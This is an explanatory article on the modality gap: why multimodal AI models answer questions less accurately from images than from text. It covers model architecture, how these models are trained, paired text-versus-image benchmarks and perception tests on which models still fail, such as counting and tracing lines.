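# Why multimodal AI models handle images and screens less well than text

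## How text and pictures enter a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, most often text and images, and usually answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to ask about photographs, scanned documents, charts and computer screens. These models often do worse when given an image than when given the same content as typed text. Researchers define this modality gap as a model's accuracy on questions given as text minus its accuracy when some or all of the same content is given as images.

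Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave the same word problem to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, once as text and once as an image of the words in black on white. In the problem, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She takes an hour to walk the first 4 miles and another hour to walk the next 2, and the model must find how fast she has to walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour for the whole trail. Given the text, the model wrote out its working. It calculated that 12 miles at 4 miles per hour takes three hours and that Marissa has used two, so she must cover the remaining 6 miles in one hour. It correctly answered 6. Given the image, it wrote no working and answered 12.

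The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On its 1,319 test questions, the same model scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images, a modality gap of about 63 points. Gaps that large are far from universal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% from text on the same questions and 96.5% from images. The pictures here contained only printed words, so a gap of any size needs explaining, starting with how each version of the problem enters the model.

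### Text

Before a language model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models use tokenizers based on a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore become one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four.

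Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in an embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. In Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, each vector has 3,840 entries. The lookup is exact, so a typed "4" always retrieves the same row, whatever font the user sees.

The vectors then go into the language backbone, the large language model at the centre of the system. It is a stack of layers (48 in Gemma 4 12B), and in each layer an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The backbone uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the backbone again. The working on Marissa's remaining hour was produced this way, so each new token could draw on everything already written.

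### Pictures

An image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and it contains no symbols to look up. The "4" in the drawn version of Marissa's problem is a cluster of dark pixels whose numbers change with the digit's font, size and exact position on the canvas. The model has to turn this grid into vectors that its backbone can process alongside text.

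The standard design first cuts an image into patches, which are small squares of pixels. Brown, Hoang and colleagues, for example, trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026). This gives 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all, and each patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The cuts fall at fixed intervals regardless of content, so a patch boundary can run through a letter.

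The patches go to a vision encoder, which turns them into more informative vectors. The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, a network with the same general design as a language model, but with its layers of attention applied to patches. One patch may hold only half a letter or a bit of blank sky, so the encoder lets every patch's vector take in information from all the others, before and after it. The encoder also needs a record of each patch's position, because a plain list of patches does not show which one was above which. Brown and colleagues used an encoder with 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The encoder produces one vector per patch, which reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels.

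Many designs then merge neighbouring vectors to keep the sequence short. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* describes how the larger and smaller members of the Gemma 4 family do this. They cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, run the encoder, and pool the results in blocks of 3 by 3, so each remaining vector represents a square of 48 by 48 pixels.

The encoder's vectors generally have a different length from the backbone's, and their numbers mean something different. A projector, a small network also called a connector or adapter, converts them. In the simplest case it multiplies by a matrix:

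v = W h + b

Here h is the encoder's vector for a patch or a merged block of patches, W is a matrix with one row for each entry in a backbone vector, b is a vector of constants, and v is the result. Training determines W and b. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean model with a linear projector of this sort, chosen for stability and efficiency. Other developers use a projector with two or more layers.

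Each v is a visual token. The system places the visual and text tokens in one sequence, and the backbone runs its layers over all of it. If a user sends a photograph and a short question, the backbone might receive 256 visual tokens followed by a dozen text tokens.

Text and visual tokens share a sequence and a vector length, but little else. A text token is one entry from a fixed list, while a visual token can take any value and corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. The drawn version of Marissa's problem therefore does not become text tokens when it enters the model. The backbone must either write out the words itself, a task called transcription or optical character recognition (OCR), or work out the answer directly from vectors that represent squares of pixels.

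### Where the visual part comes from

Developers differ mainly in how they obtain the encoder, and there are three approaches in current use.

The most common way to add vision to a language model is to train an image encoder first and attach it to the finished model. Popular choices are CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images with their captions. SigLIP 2 learned from 40 billion pairs of images and text, as Brown and colleagues note. Developers then connect the encoder to the language model with a projector and train the combination further. Some freeze the encoder at this point, so its parameters no longer change. Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide* treats frozen, separate encoders as the traditional arrangement and gives their size in other Gemma 4 models as 150 million parameters for the small models and 550 million for the medium ones. The HyperCLOVA X team left its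 encoder unfrozen throughout so that it could learn from Korean visual material.

A newer approach is to start the encoder with random weights and train it together with the language model, rather than reuse an encoder already trained for another purpose. Brown and colleagues cite Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example.

The remaining approach drops the separate encoder and feeds patches almost directly to the backbone, whose own layers must do the visual processing. Adept's Fuyu-8B, released in 2023, was an early example. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes the only model in its family built this way. Its whole visual front end is a single matrix multiplication plus position information and some rescaling. The multiplication turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers, into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The boundary of this category is a little unclear.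 Harwath and colleagues also count Inkling-Small as encoder-free, although it first passes each patch of 40 by 40 pixels through a small four-layer network. Thinking Machines, which makes the Inkling models, uses the phrase "hierarchical patch encoder" on the model card of the larger Inkling.

### Training, and why text had a head start

Developers train these models in three broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, often with images mixed in. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good responses to requests. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

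Raschka reports in *Inkling Architecture Benchmark Notes* that Inkling was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned on examples written by other models, then trained by reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. The reinforcement learning took most of the computing power used after pretraining.

Images often play a lopsided part in pretraining. Brown and colleagues, for instance, put an image's visual tokens ahead of the text that goes with it and scored the model on the text alone. For an image with visual tokens v₁ … vₘ and accompanying text t₁ … tₙ, training reduced the quantity

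L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | v₁ … vₘ, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is a sum over the text tokens, and it is small when the model gives high probability to each actual next word, given the image and the words so far. It has no term for the image itself, so training pushes the model to extract from a picture whatever helps predict the words beside it. If a caption reads "a dog on a beach", recording how many of the dog's toes are visible does not lower the loss.

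Text usually had a head start as well, because the backbone was a language model before anyone connected it to images. For Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, the developers started with Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. They then pretrained it together with a vision encoder on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images (Kimi Team, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*).

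For supervised fine-tuning, the developers went back to text only. They observed that good text examples are plentiful and varied. In preliminary trials, mixing text and visual examples gave much worse results on visual tasks, possibly because good visual examples were lacking. The text examples taught the model to handle images by writing code, for instance to measure an object by converting the picture to black and white and counting pixels. This was enough to get the model started on visual tasks, but the model sometimes ignored the image. The developers corrected that with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the picture, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems that depend on a diagram.

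Some evidence suggests that the order of training matters. Brown and colleagues held the number of image-text examples fixed and trained some models on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run. Those models ended up clearly worse at answering questions about images. The Kimi Team found something similar in a smaller comparison. Models that received images from the start scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, while models that received them only in the last fifth of pretraining scored 39.0. However, the models that received images late also received them in a much higher concentration (half of all tokens, rather than a tenth), so either change could have caused the drop.

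Some recent models did not learn text first, such as Inkling, whose pretraining data included images, audio and video. But Inkling also produces only text, which gives text a second advantage when the model answers. Reasoning models are trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they write those steps in text tokens. They can copy a number from a typed problem into the steps because both are text. They hold a picture only as visual tokens, so they must describe it in words, and anything they fail to put into words at the start is missing from the written steps that follow.

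### Five explanations for the gap

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why models do worse from images, which place the problem at different points along this path. The system may lose fine detail when it cuts an image into patches and merges them into a limited number of visual tokens. The vision encoder may produce vectors poorly suited to the task because it was trained for something else, such as matching photographs to captions. The backbone may receive the information it needs but rely instead on the wording of the question or on general knowledge. It may also take in the content correctly but reason less well than it would from text, for instance by skipping intermediate steps, as in Marissa's case. Finally, developers may have had too few good training examples that a model cannot solve without the image.

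## Measuring the gap with the same question in words and in pictures

Deciding between these explanations requires a measure that depends on little besides the form of the input. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably models solve problems, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only task groups and 64% to 89% of the groups with images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 points lower on the image groups, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.4 points lower. These gaps don't isolate the effect of using images, because the image tasks were different from the text tasks and may have been harder for other reasons.

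A paired test avoids this problem. The model gets every question both in words and in pictures, and the modality gap is then:

Gap = A(text) − A(image)

A 20-point loss is more serious for a model that starts at 50% than for one that starts at 90%, so some researchers also divide by the text score:

Relative gap = (A(text) − A(image)) / A(text)

In *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 91.3% from text and 69.3% with pictures, while InternVL3-1B, a very small open model, scored 50.2% and 28.4%. Each lost about 22 points, but that was 24% of GPT-4o's text score and 43% of InternVL3-1B's. The questions had four options, so guessing would earn 25%, and InternVL3-1B's score with pictures could hardly have fallen further.

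Both formulas compare total scores, which can hide a lot of disagreement on individual questions when errors in one format offset errors in the other. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture, counting only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly. InternVL3-14B's text and image scores were within two points of each other on all four sets of questions, yet it gave the same answer in all three formats only 78.4% of the time.

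"Modality gap" also has an older meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one. Models such as CLIP have a text encoder beside the image encoder, and training places a picture and its caption close together in a shared space of vectors. In 2022 Liang and colleagues described how the image vectors and the text vectors nonetheless gather in separate regions. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives the usual measure, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

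d = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ f(imageᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(textᵢ) ‖

Here f and g are the two encoders and n is the number of examples. This distance does not directly measure whether answers are right. The two may be related, since Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with more similar vectors for matching text and images also answered more consistently. But in the CLIP experiments the distance mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while performance got worse at some sizes. Hua and colleagues argue that the distance does not carry over naturally to models that write answers, because those models are trained to predict the next token, which does not explicitly pull matching pairs together. They therefore define the gap by accuracy.

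### Whole questions drawn as images

The easiest pair to build is a question as text and an image of that text, like the two versions of Marissa's hike. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 such pairs for *VISTA-Bench* and tested more than 30 models on them. A thousand of the questions also come with a separate picture, which appears in both versions, so only the question itself changes from text to image.

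Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 1.6 points, from 81.9% to 80.3%. GPT-5.2 fell 11.7 points, from 69.5% to 57.8%, although Sun and colleagues had found no gap for the same model on printed word problems. NEO-9B-SFT, an open model, did worst, falling from 59.5% to 28.5%.

Some of the gap depends on typography. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had an overall gap of 3.1 points, which grew to 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with a handwriting font. With large type or an ordinary font, the gap almost vanished.

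The size of the gap also depends on the questions. *PixelWorld* (Lyu, Ma and Chen, 2025) rendered several standard text benchmarks as images, with some visual noise added. With images instead of text, GPT-4o lost 0.59 points on school science questions and more than 25 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, but newer ones show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 95.9% with text to 93.8% with images on competition mathematics, and from 82.0% to 77.8% on graduate-level science.

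These pairs help separate misreading from weaker reasoning, because a researcher can check whether the model transcribed the words correctly. But they test only a small part of vision, since a model could read print perfectly and still fail to recognise a bicycle.

### Single words swapped for pictures

Hua and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Google DeepMind, took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They kept most of each question as text and replaced individual words with pictures of the things they stand for. In one question they replaced "cards", "aces" and "gas tank", among other words, and 11 of the 42 models tested answered the text version correctly but not the version with pictures.

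To build the test, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, list the words and phrases in each question that a picture could replace. A Gemini model then generated an image of each one. Three filters followed, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge:

- It checked each picture against the word's meaning in that sentence and discarded poor matches.
- It answered each question from the full text and then with the chosen words deleted. A question stayed only if the first answer was right and the second was wrong, so the pictures had to carry something the answer depended on.
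- It wrote a caption for each picture and answered the question with the captions in place of the pictures. A question stayed only if this answer was also right.

This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question.

Two people then checked 213 of the pictures by choosing the intended word from four options. They got 92.0% and 89.2% right, and their mistakes clustered in specialised subjects such as virology and chemistry. The wrong options were mostly easy to rule out, so these figures probably overstate how clear the pictures are. If mistakes were spread evenly, a third or more of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person could not identify. Some of the gap could therefore come from unclear pictures. However, the caption filter ensures that one older model could describe the pictures in every question well enough to answer it.

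All 42 models did worse with pictures than with text. The gap averaged 19.6 points, ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. A smaller gap did not always mean a higher score with pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 6.2 points, but it scored 91.4% with pictures, against 88.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Its gap was larger because it outscored Gemini 3 Flash by even more with text.

Reasoning models had a mean gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the others. The reasoning group contains many of the strongest models, so the averages alone do not show that reasoning is responsible. In a closer comparison, between two versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap of 21.1 points and its reasoning version 12.0. Asking an ordinary model to work step by step did not have this effect. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for Qwen3-VL-8B.

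Hua and colleagues tested whether the pictures lowered scores only by making the input longer. They restored the original words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. All nine models in this control stayed within one point of their text scores, so the added length did not explain the drop.

Another version of the test replaced each word with an image of the word in print. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with text, 97.6% with printed words and 90.3% with pictures of the things the words named. In six other models, too, most of the gap (between 72% and 95%) appeared only at the step from printed words to pictures. The two exceptions were weak models. LLaVA-OV-7B, for example, fell from 71.0% with text to 31.5% with printed words, and then only to 30.1% with pictures. On this one test, then, the gap was mostly a failure to recognise things in seven models and mostly a failure to read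 words in images in the other two.

On 376 questions that had both kinds of picture, models scored 4.6 points higher on average with generated pictures than with pictures retrieved from a web collection, which often contained distracting extra detail. When GPT-5-mini replaced the original judge in two of the filters, the ranking of nine models stayed the same, but the gap grew for eight of them, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 4.2 to 7.7. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact size of any gap.

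Larger training runs helped only slightly. Among open models without reasoning training, the gap was 2.8 points smaller for each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Compute accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The relative gap followed compute much more closely, falling by about 8 points for each tenfold increase. The sample contains no recent models because their developers seldom publish training compute.

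Training on swapped data did more to narrow the gap. The researchers took 116,722 text conversations, replaced words in the users' requests with pictures, and added the result to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2-VL-7B. Without the extra data, the fine-tuned model had a gap of 23.2 points. Adding the conversations as plain text widened the gap to 26.8 points, while adding the swapped versions narrowed it to 16.7.

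In a smaller repeat of the experiment with InternVL3-8B, accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while accuracy with text hardly changed. However, Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on ordinary image benchmarks stayed about the same, and training it on images of printed words did not improve its accuracy with natural pictures. The method seems to fix the specific weakness it trains on without improving the model's vision in general.

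### Chessboards, molecules and rows of shapes

Some subjects already have one standard notation in writing and another in pictures. A chess position can be a picture of the board or a line of letters and numbers that records where every piece stands. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tests 21 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions from four such subjects: chess positions, molecules, music and networks of connected points.

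GPT-5 scored 80.4% from written notation and 63.2% from pictures. The gap varied widely between subjects. In music, GPT-5 scored 80.6% from written notation and 34.3% from sheet music, while in chess it scored slightly higher from a picture of the board (74.6%) than from written notation (71.0%).

Part of the reason is that text is sometimes a poor format too. Tokenizers cut the written form of a molecule into meaningless pieces, and in chess notation they often treat two adjacent pawns, "PP", as a single token. Tang and colleagues cut the chess notation properly for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and its accuracy barely changed (54.2% before, 54.0% after). But the model had learned from text cut in the usual way, so this does not show that the usual cuts are harmless.

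*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler material that the researchers could fully control. Each item is a row of shapes, given either as a picture or as a list of names. The model must work out a hidden rule from several examples with answers, then apply it to a new row. If the rule is "give the second shape", the answer for "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". Across 38 such rules, all six open models tested, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, did worse with pictures than with names. With 16 examples, the gap ranged from 12 to 29 points.

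A small gap could be misleading here too. On rules about whether two neighbouring shapes match, the gap was close to zero because the models were guessing in both formats.

On five of the tasks, the researchers stated the rule and showed no examples. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, then got every question right from the names but only 81.0% from the pictures, so working out the rule was not the only difficulty.

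With 16 examples and no instructions, GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode scored 98.6% from pictures and 70.8% from text, a gap (text minus pictures) of minus 27.8 points. Xue and colleagues then added one sentence that told the model to learn the task from the examples. The text score rose to 100% and the picture score was almost unchanged at 99.0%, so a sentence unrelated to vision moved the gap by almost 29 points, to plus 1.0. They add that clean rows of 12 shapes may not be a good guide to natural images or cluttered scenes.

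### Why the gap is not one quantity

If each model had a single underlying modality gap, a model with a large gap on one paired test should tend to have a large gap on another. Hua and colleagues checked this for the eight models that Tang and colleagues had also tested. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.81 for text accuracy and 0.91 for accuracy with pictures, but the gaps were almost uncorrelated (−0.028).

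| Model | Text accuracy, SEAM | Gap, SEAM | Text accuracy, TokenSwap | Gap, TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 15.3 | 91.3% | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 14.4 | 83.2% | 28.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44.8% | 3.4 | 92.0% | 32.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.4% | −1.3 | 75.6% | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 52.5% | 9.8 | 94.3% | 25.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 38.2% | 2.5 | 78.8% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 7.2 | 90.9% | 17.8 |
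| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% | −4.7 | 67.7% | 14.8 |

Much of the difference between the SEAM and TokenSwap gaps probably comes from SEAM's low text scores. SEAM is hard, and even on text the smaller models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. InternVL2.5-8B scored 32.4% on SEAM's text questions, so its score could fall only about 7 points before reaching chance. On TokenSwap, it scored 75.6% on text and 37.4 points lower on images. SEAM's awkward written notations for chess and chemistry also lower its text scores, which makes the gap look smaller.

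Hua and colleagues offer a different reason, that their pictures are far more varied than SEAM's diagrams. This is also plausible, because recognising a gas tank and reading the exact arrangement of pieces on a board are different skills, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

Eight models is also a very small sample. With so few, a measured correlation of about zero is compatible with a true value anywhere between roughly −0.7 and 0.7, so it does not establish that the two gaps are unrelated. But the results for GPT-5.2 alone give some reason to doubt that a model has a single gap that holds across benchmarks. Its gap was slightly negative on Sun and colleagues' printed word problems, 8.5 points on TokenSwap and 11.7 on VISTA-Bench.

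A reported gap therefore depends on the model, the questions, how they are drawn and the text version used for comparison. An explanation of the gap on printed text may not hold for photographs or diagrams, so researchers testing an explanation need to specify which gap it is meant to explain.

### Content with no version in words

Every paired test starts from something that can be written down, which limits what it can cover. Hua and colleagues told Gemini to skip verbs, adjectives, numbers and abstract ideas unless they belonged to a clearly visual scene. They also accept that even a concrete noun can't match a picture exactly, since a word is general and a picture shows one particular thing. In the chess pairs, the text holds slightly more information than the picture, because the notation records whether a player may still castle, which is not always clear from a picture of the board.

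Layout is harder to put into words. Lyu and colleagues tested models on images of presentation slides and on text that software had extracted from them. Every model scored higher with the images, Gemini 1.5 Flash by 34 points. The extracted text had probably lost the arrangement of the slides, and with it some of what the questions asked about, so this large negative gap does not mean the model handles images better than text.

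Some questions may have no fair text version. If the question is whether two lines in a drawing cross, a description that mentions the crossing gives away the answer, and one that leaves it out makes the question impossible to answer. Listing the lines' coordinates turns it into an arithmetic problem. The same difficulty arises with the exact bend of a wire or the resemblance between two faces. A model has to rely on the image alone for these questions, so there is no text score to compare with its image score, and researchers have to compare it with people instead.

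## Visual tasks that people find easy and models fail

A fair comparison with people needs questions that test little besides sight, but most questions about pictures also test other things. Suppose a photograph shows a dial thermometer stuck in a roast chicken, and the question is how many more degrees the meat needs before it is safe to eat. To answer, a model has to see that the needle points to 68°C, know that the US government recommends 74°C for chicken, and subtract. Reading the needle is perception, which means getting information from the image. Recalling the recommended temperature takes knowledge, because the picture doesn't show it, and subtracting is reasoning.

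A model that answers 16 instead of 6 may have misread the needle as 58, misremembered the recommendation as 84 or subtracted incorrectly, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. A model can also misperceive an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers to questions that needed both perception and reasoning.

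Poor perception may also cause failures that look like poor reasoning. In ARC puzzles, the solver is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Researchers widely use these puzzles to measure reasoning, but Wang, Huang and colleagues traced about 80% of models' failures on them to perception (*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*).

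Some benchmarks are therefore designed to isolate one ability. Moonshot AI's *Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces a test of knowledge in which models name what a picture shows, so the score mostly reflects what they have memorised. Tests of perception use pictures that any adult can understand without special knowledge.

### Tests that people pass easily

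Two tests from 2024 drew attention to the problem. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* used simple drawings to test, for instance, whether models could tell if two circles overlap or count how many times two lines cross. BLINK turned classic problems from computer vision research into questions that a person can answer at a glance. Models did much worse than people on both. Newer models have caught up on some tests of that period. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe two other tests that require a model to read the image, MMVP and CV-Bench, as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Researchers have responded with harder tests, and four from 2026 cover most of these skills.

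Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *PerceptionBench* from the mistakes that leading models made on 42 existing benchmarks. They looked for the earliest error in each wrong answer and sorted the perception errors into ten basic skills, such as counting, judging depth and locating objects. They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions, each testing one skill. None of the sixteen models they tested reached 60%.

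*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces leaderboard scores from September, in which GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 59.7%. Its scores on individual skills ranged from 76.7% for locating objects to 26.9% for avoiding hallucination, which means not reporting things that aren't in the image. Seed 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, scored almost five points lower overall but 49.8% on avoiding hallucination, so models with similar totals can have quite different weaknesses.

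ActiveVision, a benchmark by Zhang, Tao and colleagues at the University of Southern California, has 17 tasks that require looking at an image more than once. The solver has to count scattered items, follow a path or compare shapes in different parts of the image. A person tracing one rope through a tangle, for example, moves their eyes along it and goes back when they lose it. To make each image, a program draws random shapes and curves and records the right answer. An image generator then redraws the result as a realistic photograph, turning loops into ropes on driftwood and coloured regions into fields seen from the air. Because the shapes and positions are arbitrary, a short description in words loses details needed to answer the question.

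Three people averaged 96.1% on the test's 85 questions, taking about half a minute on each. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Each question is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is far too large to be explained by the small number of questions. The high human scores suggest that the image generator seldom altered the drawings in ways that made the recorded answers wrong.

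*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian, tests models on things that a scene implies without showing them. The researchers wrote 3,466 questions and kept 522, of which 288 are about images and 234 about videos. They discarded any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer immediately, and any that needed expert knowledge. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example that shows a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. The existing gaps have room for both, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all got this wrong three times out of three.

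Twenty people scored 93.1% on the 522 questions. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. With the pictures and videos removed, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could guess very few answers from the questions alone.

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the image does not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. Perception has a large share even though the test excluded pure perception, because the category covers visible properties such as size, geometry and the direction something faces. For example, a model has to judge the width of the gaps before it can decide whether two books fit.

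*HumanSightBench* (November 2026), the newest of the four, gives the most detailed picture of current models. Su, Lin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, kept a question only if three people independently got it right and the text alone did not give the answer away. They then removed questions that were already easy for models, which left 2,876. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of these and Qwen 3.8 Max 63.9%.

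Removing the easy questions lowers these scores, so they do not estimate how often a model errs in everyday use. Su and colleagues also count a question as solved if any of three attempts is right, which raises the scores above what a model would get with one attempt.

### Which skills still fail

The table gives the share of questions solved in HumanSightBench for nine of its 21 skills.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.8 Max | GPT-6 Astra |
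|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns in grids | 54.3% | 63.0% | 92.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
| Recognising outlines | 24.6% | 54.1% | 68.9% |
| Judging orientation and viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Reading the content of text | 16.8% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
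| Counting | 10.7% | 22.9% | 27.5% |

Counting is the clearest remaining failure. In an earlier round with a slightly different set of models, all eight failed every attempt at 61.8% of the counting questions. One picture contained 106 rings of the same colour as a marked ring. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and Seed Evolving, another ByteDance model, answered 171, 150 and 150. Su and colleagues describe the models' written working as a region-by-region count based on made-up coordinates.

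When models miscounted in ActiveVision, they usually counted too few items. The share they missed grew with the number in the picture, as if they had not scanned all of it. Crowding seems to matter a good deal. GPT-5.6 Sol got 62.4% of PerceptionBench's counting questions right but only 10.7% of HumanSightBench's, from which the researchers had removed the easy cases.

Results on line tracing are more mixed. ActiveVision includes three tasks in which the solver lists, in order, the labels or regions along a curve. Across 18 runs with different models and settings, no model got a single list completely right, and most had gone wrong by the second item. GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, solving 84% of them while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28%. But there are probably only 25 of these questions, since every model's score is a multiple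 of 4%. The lines are also probably simpler than ActiveVision's ropes, since GPT-5.5, a close predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only one of ActiveVision's 25 path-following questions. GPT-6 Astra may well be able to follow an ordinary line in a diagram but still fail on a long tangle.

Some of ActiveVision's tasks show two panels and ask which parts differ. Models missed most of the real differences but seldom reported a false one, so they seem to have answered "same" when they could not tell. GPT-5.5 missed every difference at its three highest reasoning-effort settings.

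Models are also unreliable at judging position, direction and size. One picture in HumanSightBench shows a fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look to the left. Four leading models each answered three times that it was looking at the viewer. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, misjudging size or fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether something is usable or would fit.

### Reading damaged text

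Models have become very good at reading clean print, but people can also read text that has been cut up or written over. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visible Yet Unreadable*. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in two and joined halves of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green on top of each other.

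Ten native readers identified every item. No model got more than about 5% of the Chinese idioms exactly right, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%. Some words were much easier for the models than others. They read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of attempts but never read "hardware" correctly, although people noticed no difference in difficulty.

The English result probably understates what the models could do. The prompt told them to answer with the word alone, without explanation or thinking, which rules out working through the letters one by one. The more detailed version of the prompt also described the halves as "diagonally fused", when they were printed over each other. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

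Newer models still have the related weakness of reading what they expect instead of what is written. One HumanSightBench question asks for the text in a jagged speech bubble, the kind comics use for shouting. The text is the misspelling "cirto", but GPT-6 Astra, Qwen 3.8 Max and two other models all read it as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on all three attempts. Their knowledge of language interfered with their perception. The same habit would usually help a model read a blurred word in an ordinary document, but it is a liability when reading serial numbers and names or when proofreading.

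### More thinking, zooming and code

People get better at these tasks by taking more time, but models gain little from longer reasoning. When Zhang, Tao and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting, its accuracy on ActiveVision rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per question rose almost a hundredfold. With reasoning off, the model did no better when it was given the image than when it wasn't. Spending 31 times more per question on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

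Scores improved more when the researchers gave the same questions to coding agents, which can write and run programs that analyse the image. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. Most of the gain came on comparison tasks, because a program can cut out two shapes and measure them. Path-following stayed difficult, and of 25 questions Claude Fable 5 answered 10 correctly and GPT-5.5 answered one. No agent correctly answered any question about the number of loops in a tangle.

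The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes per question, and they often failed to notice errors in their programs' output. For a picture of a hedge maze, an agent wrote a program to separate hedges from paths. The program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and so connected two openings that no path joins. The agent then coloured in the resulting route, looked at the picture and reported that the route never crossed a hedge. A person would have seen the mistake at once. Code can therefore do some of the visual work, but the model still needs perception to check the result.

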